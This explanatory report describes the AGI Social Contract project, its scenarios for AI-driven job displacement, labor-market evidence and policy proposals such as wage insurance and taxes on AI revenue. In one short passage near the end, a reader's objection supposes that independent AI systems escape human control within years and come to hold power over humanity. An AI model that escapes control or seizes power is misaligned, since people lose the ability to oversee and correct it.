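# The AGI Social Contract Project: Economic Futures After AGI and Proposals for Sharing the Gains

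## What the project is and where it came from

The AGI Social Contract is a consortium of economists, policy researchers and political thinkers who look for ways to keep people economically secure if artificial intelligence does most of the work people are now paid to do. Deric Cheng, an AI policy researcher, launched it in April 2025 at Convergence Analysis, a small think tank. He now leads it from the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. The consortium's main product is an anthology of essays, and Cheng has also run a summit and supervised junior researchers on the same subject.

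Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the project uses the term, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. This definition excludes manual work, which Cheng expects machines to take over later because every robot costs money to build, deploy and maintain. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. The labor share is the fraction of national income that is paid for work. If a country earns $100 and $60 goes to workers, the labor share is 60%, and the other 40% (the capital share) goes to the owners of assets.

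The "social contract" in the project's name is an implicit economic bargain. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) describes it as people contributing labor and taxes in return for income, security and a stake in the economy. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had used the idea of a social contract to explain why citizens owe obedience to a government. On Cheng's account, the idea expanded in the industrial age to cover workers and employers too. Cheng called this bargain "centuries-old", and a reader of the essay objected that slavery, indentured servitude and violence against union organizers fill much of those centuries. Cheng agreed entirely. The bargain is better understood as a fairly recent gain, won by workers in some countries, that AI would threaten.

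### The Threshold 2030 conference

The project grew out of a conference. Convergence Analysis works on existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists a team of nine, a 2024 budget of $950,000, and funding from individual donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Much of the team's research was scenario planning, which involves describing several possible futures and asking what would help in each, without first deciding which is most likely.

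On 30 and 31 October 2024, Convergence and the forecasting platform Metaculus applied that method to economics at Threshold 2030 in Boston, with $77,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Convergence reported 30 participants in its summary of the results, but 25 in its impact review. They included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT, Stanford, the OECD and the United Nations. The organizers gave them three possible levels of AI capability for 2030 and, for many exercises, asked them to set aside their own views about which was likely.

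At the weakest level, AI systems are improved versions of the language models of 2024. They respond to human direction and do not act independently. At the middle level, AI outperforms people on 95% of well-scoped tasks but does worse at combining tasks, handling varied responsibilities and communicating with people. It still needs oversight. At the strongest level, AI surpasses people in all cognitive work and can be a "drop-in" replacement in nearly any job.

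Two years later, the weakest level is out of date, and readers can mostly ignore what conference participants wrote about it. AI systems in late 2026 work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The middle level is a closer fit. Windfall Trust's *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1*, the first issue of a newsletter that Cheng co-writes, compared two tests of earlier agents. On well-specified professional tasks, judges preferred one Claude model's work to that of professionals 47% of the time. On real freelance projects, agents succeeded less than 2.5% of the time. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are out of date, but the middle level describes this kind of gap between well-specified tasks and whole jobs. AI is not yet a drop-in replacement for nearly every worker.

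In the first day's main exercise, worldbuilding, participants worked independently and wrote more than a hundred pages on how each level of AI would play out. At the weakest level, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative industries. At the strongest, some described 40% unemployment, with governments paying a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a work requirement or means test. They expected transport and tech-heavy fields to automate first, while workers in skilled physical jobs and high-prestige professions would more often use AI as an aid.

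On the second day, five groups drew causal models. Each diagram ran from things an observer could measure, through intermediate variables, to an economic outcome. For example, the median length of a clinical trial in 2030 can be measured. It depends partly on how regulators treat AI drug testing, and that treatment affects total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Other groups modeled how fast AI spreads, how it affects developing countries, and how it changes quality of life. The inequality group used the Palma ratio, which compares the income share of the richest 10% with that of the poorest 40%. Its example was transport, where self-driving cars could lead to a few owners controlling ride-hailing fleets.

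Participants also answered ten forecasting questions on the Metaculus website, and here the mood was much calmer. For 2030 they predicted:

- 9% fewer programmers and 6% more physicians than in 2024
- a 2% rise in global unemployment
- a stable labor share worldwide
- a rise of $2.56 a day in global median income, roughly in line with existing trends

The summary gives the unemployment figure without saying whether it means percentage points or a relative change, and the second would be tiny.

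The 40% unemployment and the 2% rise come from exercises that asked different questions. The worldbuilding exercise asked what would follow if AI could do all cognitive work by 2030. The forecasts set aside the three levels and relied on participants' own expectations about AI. For example, a hypothetical participant might give the strongest level a 5% chance, expect 40% unemployment if it happens, and expect unemployment to stay at 5% otherwise. Their average forecast would be 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.75%, a rise of less than two percentage points. If they reported a median instead, the forecast would stay at 5%. Someone can therefore hold both views consistently, and a mild forecast is not evidence that strong AI would have mild effects.

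Convergence also concluded from the forecasts that AI will spread slowly through 2030 even if its capabilities advance fast. The forecasts alone can't establish this, because a participant who expects weak AI in 2030 would give much the same numbers as one who expects strong AI that few firms have adopted. The written exercises are better support, since participants in them expected poor infrastructure and institutional inertia to hold back adoption even at the advanced levels.

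A debate on the labor share ended similarly. One side argued that the share would rise, because AI makes workers more productive and diffusion takes time. The other argued that AI was already shifting from helping workers to replacing them in call centers, content creation and transportation. By the end, most participants predicted a roughly stable share in 2030, reasoning that it had stayed flat through earlier technological shifts such as the internet. They were much less sure about the years after that. The pessimism at Threshold 2030 was mainly about the long term, when many participants expected displaced workers, wider inequality and a falling labor share.

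### From a research gap to an anthology

Participants could point to plenty of research on what AI might do to the economy, but the organizers reported a "glaring lack" of work on concrete policies in response. In its March 2025 impact review, Convergence Analysis called the AGI Social Contract its largest current initiative and presented it as building on Threshold 2030. The review overstated the gap when it claimed that no organization was working on economic outcomes after AGI. By late 2024, the Future of Life Institute, one of Convergence's own funders, was already turning its work on the Windfall Trust into a separate nonprofit.

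Cheng published the launch essay on 10 April 2025. It argues that AGI could break the economic bargain by replacing workers and sending the gains to owners of capital, and it asks researchers to spell out exactly what governments should do. Cheng named fourteen contributors:

- Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia
- Iason Gabriel and Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind
- Deger Turan, chief executive of Metaculus
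- Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI governance research center
- Dylan Hadfield of MIT
- Seth Lazar of the Australian National University
- Peter Salib of the University of Houston
- Colleen McKenzie and Philip Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute
- Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation
- Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*
- Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher
- Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust

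Most of the group's fourteen members come from AI governance, law, philosophy or computer science. Economists are the smallest part of the group, although Cheng described its members as leading economists, policy researchers and political thinkers.

The project planned to publish a new essay roughly every two weeks. Some would propose principles for an economy in which AI does much of the production, and others would design specific policies. Cheng gave five examples of planned topics. The first was a revision of the OECD's global minimum tax on corporations to deal with very profitable AI companies that replace local workers. The second was a program of unemployment benefits, retraining and health insurance called Automation Adjustment Assistance, modeled on the US program for workers who lose their jobs to trade. The third was an update to the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies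 to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. The fourth was contracts or insurance to settle who pays when an AI agent does harm, and the fifth was limited economic rights for agents, modeled on corporate legal personhood. A research agenda accompanied the essay, listing a few dozen open questions and pointing to existing work.

These were intentions, and some of the people listed may not have written an essay. Yelizarova did. *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend, meaning recurring payments to individuals across borders from a fund that would hold part of the wealth AI creates. The essay carries the anthology's sign-up notice, and its acknowledgments thank Cheng and Korinek. It also overlaps with the promised Windfall Clause update, since Yelizarova argues that the original pledge is too weak because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put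 off reaching the threshold indefinitely. Yelizarova's essay and Cheng's introduction can be placed in the series with confidence.

Several related works are not part of the project. Convergence published the Threshold 2030 report in February 2025 and Cheng's taxonomy of jobs that resist automation a month later. The newsletter and the Windfall Policy Atlas, a collection of policy options, belong to the Windfall Trust. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) was written for the magazine *AI Frontiers*.

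Cheng also recruited junior researchers to work on the policy gap. Convergence ran a fellowship with the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs newcomers with mentors. In spring 2025 Cheng offered a similar project through FIG, another research fellowship, where Korinek and Jacobs led other projects on AI and the economy. Each of Cheng's fellows would spend about twelve weeks evaluating one concrete policy for an economy after AGI and publish a paper on it. According to the advertisement, the collection would "immediately become the seminal work" in the field. FIG's general guide is five to ten hours a week, or 60 to 120 hours per paper, so it is safer to treat the results as first explorations. Cheng puts the total number of fellows at thirty.

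### The move to the Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust began with a narrower purpose than it has now. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* proposes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, possibly financed by AI companies' windfall profits. The fund would pay income to the poorest people first and work toward a minimum income for everyone. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the organization that emerged in 2025 as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects, and introduces Brown as its founder and chief executive.

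Cheng moved to the trust between the spring and the end of August 2025. FIG still listed him at Convergence when it took applications in March. In *The AI Summit Where Everyone Agreed on Bad News*, published in TIME's AI newsletter on 30 August, Perrigo (2025) identified him as the trust's Director of Research.

The "AGI social contract summit", which Cheng had organized in Sweden earlier in the month, prompted that article. Eighteen people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD and other groups spent a week discussing how AI might change the relationship between workers, governments and corporations. They produced four draft statements. The first two are that AI is likely to worsen inequality within countries and will increase it between countries with AI infrastructure and countries without. The other two are more tentative. They are that AI-driven inequality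 may let the wealthy dominate politics, and that the falling value of labor could disempower most people. Cheng first described the statements as a consensus. After publication he told TIME that some participants disagreed with some of them, and that everyone had attended in a personal capacity. TIME corrected the article, but the headline still says that everyone agreed. The statements are best read as the general view of a small, invited group, and they don't represent the participants' employers.

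In practice the Windfall Trust now houses the project. The launch essay first appeared on the project's own Substack, but the trust's Substack now carries it along with Yelizarova's essay, and CSIS lists it as a Windfall Trust publication. The break with Convergence is incomplete, since Convergence Analysis and Windfall Trust's *TAI Econ Discussion* invites people to an online group on the economics of transformative AI that both organizations support. Cheng still presents the AGI Social Contract as a consortium he leads alongside his job at the trust.

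The trust has continued to use the scenario method under its own name. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop that the two organizations held in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. Forty-six people from AI labs, organized labor, civil society and international organizations mapped two very different futures for AI, then worked backward to identify steps worth taking in 2026 in either case.

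## Why the project thinks AGI would separate work from economic security

People without much wealth live on wages, and they can bargain for decent ones because employers need their labor. In the launch essay, Cheng argues that AGI would remove much of that need. The argument has five premises:

1. AGI will replace workers, whereas earlier technology mostly made them more productive.
2. Displaced workers will have nowhere good to go, because AI will take over the jobs they could most easily move into at about the same time.
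3. A few superstar firms, which dominate their sectors with very few employees relative to their revenue, will capture most of the gains.
4. Workers will lose bargaining power, so their wages and their chances of moving up will shrink.
5. Markets will not correct this by themselves.

If all five hold, the economy could grow very fast while most people become less secure. Cheng compares this to Engels' pause, a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew while workers' wages stagnated.

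### Cheng's scenario

The essay gives little detail on how this would happen. Cheng gave more in *A Plausible AI Economic Scenario*, a draft he posted under his own name in October 2025. In its scenario, only four to six technology giants can afford the computing power and talent to build the best models. They reach human-level AI and then go beyond it. Competition pushes the price down until everyone has a "personal superintelligence in their pocket" for almost nothing.

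Other companies use this technology to build AI services and robots for particular industries. Digital services can expand at little extra cost, so one to three companies come to dominate each sector, and 10 to 20 superstar firms drive most new growth in each major region. They include young companies like Waymo and incumbents like the American health care provider Kaiser Permanente. A software firm might earn billions with a couple of hundred employees, and a large transport company might replace millions of drivers with thousands of technicians.

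In Cheng's scenario, ordinary people have AI too, but they can't compete with these firms at scale. He compares them to owners of small online shops, because anyone can start one but nearly all online shopping goes through big portals such as Amazon.

Employers first stop hiring and later cut jobs, mostly during recessions. Cheng cites research finding that up to 90% of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession. Former office workers crowd into service and manual jobs and push wages down there. The result is a second Engels' pause, which arrives years rather than decades after the technology. Cheng doesn't expect the economy to collapse.

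### Whether AI will replace workers

For the first premise, the launch essay cites Oxford and IMF studies for the estimate that AI could directly replace 30% to 47% of jobs, but neither study measured how many jobs AI could directly replace.

The 47% figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on nine characteristics of those occupations, such as how much persuasion or manual dexterity they require. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations that scored above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs, and Frey and Osborne called them "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to forecast how employment would change.

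The 47% also covers the wrong jobs for Cheng's purpose. Frey and Osborne rated transport, production and office support as high risk, but most management, engineering, science and education as low risk. AGI would threaten the jobs they rated low risk, so the figure is a poor guide to AGI's effects and could be too high or too low.

In the IMF staff study *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) examine exposure to AI, which covers both jobs that AI could assist and jobs it could take over. They conclude that college-educated workers are more exposed to AI but also better placed to benefit from it. They expect incomes to rise for most workers if productivity gains are large enough.

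Employers' behavior since 2022 is a better test. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they let more go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for people's tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly complements workers.

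This is the best current support for the first premise, and it also shows that replacement is only one of AI's effects. It doesn't prove causation, because the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

Broader figures are harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the shortfall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes similar doubts about job postings, which began falling in exposed occupations in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates probably aren't the only cause, though, since the gap that Brynjolfsson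 and colleagues found persists after they account for rates.

Studies disagree on whether unemployment has risen more among workers who are more exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found a larger rise in more exposed occupations, especially among young workers. SIEPR used an exposure measure from 2021, which may explain some of the difference. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment in October 2026.

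So far, the evidence fits a hiring slowdown for young office workers much better than mass replacement. Cheng could reply that the large cuts will come in the next recession. He may be right, and if so, a calm labor market during an expansion is only weak evidence against his scenario.

### Where displaced workers could go

Cheng's second premise depends on job clusters, groups of related occupations that people can move between fairly easily. Moving between clusters is harder, so a construction worker is unlikely to become a programmer. If AI takes over one job in a cluster, workers can move to another, but if it takes over most of the cluster at once, they may stay unemployed for a long time.

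Workers tend to stay within clusters of related occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined unemployed Americans who had left management, professional, sales or office jobs and then found work. Only 19% of them took a job outside those fields, and the figure was 10% for managers and professionals alone.

There are also early signs that people struggle to move into other work. Kaymak found that unemployment in exposed occupations rose because workers took longer to find new jobs, not because they were leaving their old ones faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they shifted to lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent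 College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Both results can be true, since a graduate who settles for a worse job is not unemployed, and an average for all graduates can hide problems in a few majors.

Clusters matter less over a generation. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, modeled young workers who choose their first occupation partly for what it will teach them. When automation hits one career path, newcomers choose others, which softens the effect on relative wages but does little for established workers such as a 50-year-old accountant.

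A month before the launch essay, while at Convergence Analysis, Cheng tried to identify the jobs that would remain if AI outperformed people at all cognitive and physical work and had spread through a rich economy. He calls the resulting paper, *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* (2025), a light thought exercise, and its numbers are guesses.

| Category | Examples | Why people keep the work | What Cheng expects |
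|---|---|---|---|
| Intent communicators | Software developers, project managers | They find out what clients and colleagues want and specify it for the AI | 40–80% fewer people per system, but more systems |
| Interpersonal specialists | Therapists, tutors, nannies, hospice caregivers | Customers value human presence | AI does most online work; little automation of in-person work until robots are cheap |
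| Decision arbiters | Judges, legislators, executives | People don't trust AI with final decisions | Steady demand and slow automation |
| Authentic creatives | Singers, actors, memoir writers | Audiences care that a person made the work | AI makes 95–99% of content; human work keeps an outsized share of attention and revenue |
| Low-volume artisans | Violin makers, restoration specialists | The market is too small to justify special robots | Hard to predict |
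| Manual dexterity specialists | Plumbers, firefighters, surgeons | Varied physical work is expensive to automate | Strong resistance until robots cost less than workers |

Most of these categories could not employ many people. A society needs only so many judges, and low-volume artisans serve small markets by definition. If each software system needs 40% to 80% fewer people, companies would have to run between 1.7 and 5 times as many systems to keep employment steady. The remaining categories are in-person care and skilled manual work.

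Cheng expects demand for in-person workers to grow, partly because more people will be looking for such jobs. But a larger supply of workers lowers wages, and employers then hire more people because they are cheaper, not because demand has risen. The taxonomy alone therefore supports the view that human jobs will survive, but not that they will pay as well as the jobs people lost. To keep wages from falling, something else would have to raise demand for physical work and care.

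### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues' model includes such a force. Cheng lists Korinek as a contributor, but the paper is separate from the project. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper.

The model splits American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In the model, AI can automate or assist only cognitive tasks. The authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all tasks. By 2030 that share reaches 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. The more extreme scenarios also assume that AI more often works without a person, creates fewer new human tasks and makes it harder for displaced workers to find jobs. The authors don't assign probabilities to the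 scenarios.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
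| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario is close to a second Engels' pause. Capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total labor income is almost unchanged. Cognitive workers, about 62% of the workforce, earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026.

The substantial scenario is much milder, and knowledge workers' pay would still go up. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, describes their wages as not rising, but that is true only in comparison with an economy without AI, where wages grow by around 2% a year.

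In the model, manual wages rise in every scenario because cognitive and physical tasks complement each other. If AI makes building designs and permits faster to produce, for example, developers start more projects and need more construction workers. Cheng expects manual wages to fall as displaced office workers crowd into manual jobs. This crowding also happens in the model, but the added demand outweighs it. In versions of the extreme scenario where cognitive employment barely falls, other wages end up 70% higher than without AI, compared with only 21% higher where it falls by 28.5%.

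Displaced workers can move to other occupations, but this takes time, so unemployment rises. Losing 21.5% of cognitive jobs would displace about 13% of all workers, and noncognitive occupations would have to grow by roughly a third to employ them all.

These wage gains depend on two assumptions. The first is that robots don't improve quickly, which is why the analysis stops at 2030. Cheng's taxonomy also has robots replacing manual workers later, in a second phase that could be decades away. Manual wages could therefore rise for years and then fall, in which case Cheng would be wrong about the first phase but perhaps right about the second.

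The other assumption is that the economy can add capital, such as data centers, fairly quickly. If it can't, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above it.

Outside economists who reviewed the model disagreed about the scenarios. Some saw the extreme one as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

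### Superstar firms and bargaining power

The model assumes perfectly competitive markets, so it can't be used to test Cheng's third premise. But income in the model shifts from labor to capital without any firm having market power, so Cheng's conclusion that workers get a smaller share doesn't depend on superstar firms. Superstar firms would also concentrate capital income among fewer owners.

I find this the weakest part of the scenario.

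Cheng expects AI to be nearly free, so a superstar firm's advantage has to come from something else, such as vehicles, hospitals, private data or an existing customer base. That is plausible in transport and health care, but less so in law, accounting or software, where companies mainly sell expertise and cheap AI would help newcomers enter. Amazon's hold on online shopping depends heavily on warehouses and delivery, which a small law firm doesn't need. Even two or three dominant firms might compete on price, which would give customers some of the gains. Cheng offers no estimates that would settle these questions.

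The same step in the scenario conflicts with a more hopeful view, that AI will strengthen workers by giving each of them cheap expert help. Cheng accepts that everyone will have this help but denies that it will be enough for them to compete. Current evidence supports the hopeful view in some occupations, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found stable or growing employment where AI complements workers, especially experienced ones. Workers keep that advantage only as long as AI works better with a person than without one.

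The fourth premise follows fairly directly from the first two. An employer who can replace workers with AI has less to fear from a strike or a resignation. But workers would not all be affected equally. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, electricians would have more bargaining power than ever, while office workers would lose theirs.

On the fifth premise, markets in the model raise pay where labor is scarce, but they don't compensate the people who lose. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive occupations lose, and a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up that loss. Korinek and colleagues note that after past shocks, such as Chinese import competition, such compensation mostly did not happen on its own.

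### Objections about history and human control

Cheng has conceded that the "centuries-old" bargain leaves out slavery and coerced labor. Another reader of the launch essay objected that societies have always renegotiated their social contracts as economies changed, so AGI calls for nothing new. This is a fair criticism of the essay's framing, but the history also supports Cheng's argument. Workers won much of the modern bargain by organizing, and they could do so because employers needed them. If AGI ends that need, workers would enter the next renegotiation without their main source of leverage.

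Other readers thought Cheng wasn't taking AGI seriously enough. One expected humanity to stay fully in control of superhuman AI for less than five years. Independent AI systems would then emerge and later hold more power than humanity. After that, people would either flourish because the AIs cared about them or die, and the labor share would hardly matter.

Cheng's argument assumes that people stay in control, and he doesn't defend that assumption in the essay or the scenario. If people kept control only briefly, the economic problem would still be real, since the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario takes less than four years, but slow remedies would be much less useful. Anthropic expects that scenario to require AI that improves itself, so Cheng's economic case is strongest under the conditions in which human control is most in doubt.

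## Supporting displaced workers and taxing an automated economy

The right policy depends heavily on how fast AI changes the economy. In their June 2026 roadmap, Cheng and Schaal try to reconcile two camps that disagree about the pace. One sees AI as a "normal technology" that will raise productivity and gradually move workers into new jobs, as earlier technologies did. The other expects AI to hollow out the working class within a decade. Cheng and Schaal think each camp describes a different stage of the same transition, and that the stages may overlap.

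| Stage | What they expect | Policies they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Sudden job losses in exposed occupations, especially in a recession | Wage insurance, retraining, larger unemployment benefits, temporary public jobs |
| Medium term | Wider displacement, superstar firms, a growing gap between countries, pressure on tax revenue | Tax reform, investment in AI industries, subsidies for jobs such as elder care, stronger collective bargaining |
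| Long term | Work stops being a reliable route to economic security | Public ownership of AI wealth, basic services |

The roadmap organizes policies well, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. If AI is a normal technology, displaced workers will keep finding new jobs and the third stage will never arrive. Cheng and Schaal find it "hard to conceive" of a long run without massive restructuring, so they share the displacement camp's view but expect the change later. That camp could also object that the roadmap sets no dates. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the first two stages together would take less than four years.

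The stages also don't specify when a government should begin. Cheng and Schaal note that spreading capital ownership widely would take decades, so that work would have to start now. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a framework from Anthropic that ties policies to the unemployment level instead. Capital accounts and wage insurance would start now, larger unemployment benefits would follow if unemployment reached recession levels, and UBI-style payments and new taxes would come only if unemployment rose above any previous level. A government could adopt this framework without deciding which camp is right.

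According to Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the atlas's proposals range from responses to near-term job losses to plans for a future in which human labor has lost its economic power. *Windfall Policy Atlas*, a short notice from IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, mentions retraining and universal basic capital among them. The trust's announcement doesn't explain how the trust chose or ranked the proposals, so a policy's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

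### Wage insurance and short-time work

Wage insurance supports people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The American version covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid up to half the difference in wages for up to two years, so someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could receive $5,000 a year. Payments began only once the person had started a new job, which gave people a reason to accept one sooner.

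The roadmap says this program raised the probability of employment by "8% to 17%". Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) report the same figures in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, but as percentage points, so the roadmap understates the early effect. If 50 of every 100 displaced workers would otherwise have had jobs, a gain of 8 to 17 percentage points would raise that number to between 58 and 67, while a gain of 8% to 17% would raise it only to between 54 and 59. The roadmap also omits that the effect faded to zero after four years.

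Hyman and colleagues used records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so the researchers subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose applications to the trade program had failed. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26%) more over four years, mainly because they went back to work about three months sooner. They were no more likely to change industries or find better jobs.

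The program has since closed to new applicants. Its authorization lapsed, and people who lost jobs after June 30, 2022 can't receive benefits (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*).

Cheng and Schaal also count Germany's Kurzarbeit, or short-time work, as wage insurance, although it supports workers who keep their jobs. An employer with too few orders cuts their hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Workers return to full hours when demand recovers. The roadmap credits Kurzarbeit with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis.

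That slump was temporary, but if AI has permanently taken over someone's tasks, the hours won't come back, and short-time work only delays the layoff. Short-time work could still soften the recessions in which Cheng expects most cuts.

### Automation Adjustment Assistance

Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who is a listed contributor to the project, have outlined a version of the Automation Adjustment Assistance that Cheng promised in the project's launch essay. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), the program could start with about $700 million a year, similar to funding for the trade program, and grow or shrink with displacement. A tax on AI revenue at the most highly valued companies could pay for any expansion.

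That budget would suit a pilot program. Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time. Divided among them, $700 million a year is about $233 each.

Deciding who qualifies for support is harder than setting the budget. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the trade program failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help. AI's role in a layoff can be harder to establish than the role of imports. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, reports that New York now requires employers to disclose when AI automation causes a mass layoff, but the disclosure depends on employers' own accounts of why they laid people off.

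Even with better paperwork, these programs would also miss the group that AI appears to have hurt most so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mostly cut back on hiring young people, and a graduate whom nobody hires gets no layoff notice and has no earlier wage to insure.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes a separate program for workers displaced by AI. Nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so the article recommends strengthening general protections such as unemployment insurance, which pays laid-off workers whatever the cause. Dynan and colleagues see the same advantage, but they point out that benefits usually replace about half of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, and someone changing occupation may need longer.

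Other designs avoid the question of cause. The Progressive Policy Institute, with funding from OpenAI, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small payment to everyone, which could grow if jobs became permanently scarce. Of these, only the universal payment would clearly cover a graduate who has never been hired.

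### When many occupations shrink at once

Wage insurance helps people accept jobs sooner, but it doesn't create jobs. When a few thousand workers receive it, they can find work faster without using up the vacancies. If millions receive it during a general shortage of office jobs, one person may get hired sooner by taking a job that another would have gotten. The program might then cost far more, because fewer recipients would be working and paying taxes. Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance more than paid for itself, but they caution that their calculation leaves out such economy-wide effects.

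They also found that wage insurance worked about equally well in areas with high and low unemployment. This is encouraging, but a weak local job market is a milder test than a nationwide fall in demand for office workers.

The trade shock was also smaller. The US lost about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, while in Dynan and colleagues' scenario 3 million people are out of work at any one time. AI's effects would probably be more spread out geographically, though, so fewer towns would lose their main employer.

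The automation of American telephone operators' work may be a better guide. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that, a decade after mechanical switches took over this work, the operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored occupations on how well their workers could handle losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median scores, and the other 10.6 million are less prepared. Even adaptable workers need vacancies to move into, though, and the scores don't measure how many there would be.

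Governments could create jobs directly. The roadmap cites a South Korean program that provided work for roughly 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. Dynan and colleagues suggest personal care jobs, because the work needs little equipment, some of it needs little training, and an aging population will want more of it. In the 1930s, two U.S. federal programs each employed about 3 million people, when the labor force was about 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million people per program.

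### What happens to tax revenue

These programs would cost most when wages, the main source of tax revenue, were shrinking. Brookings reports that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor.

Tax revenue falls when income shifts from workers to owners of capital who pay a lower rate. As a simplified example, suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If the labor share falls to 40% and output stays the same, it collects 12 + 9 = 21. Output would have to grow by about 14% to make up the loss.

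AI might well deliver that growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than without AI and the labor share is 45.2%. With the illustration's tax rates, revenue would be 28.8, which is 20% more than without AI but a smaller share of GDP. The countries most at risk are those that lose wages to foreign AI systems and gain little of the growth. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives the present-day example of Google, which pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the US but earns less than half of its revenue there.

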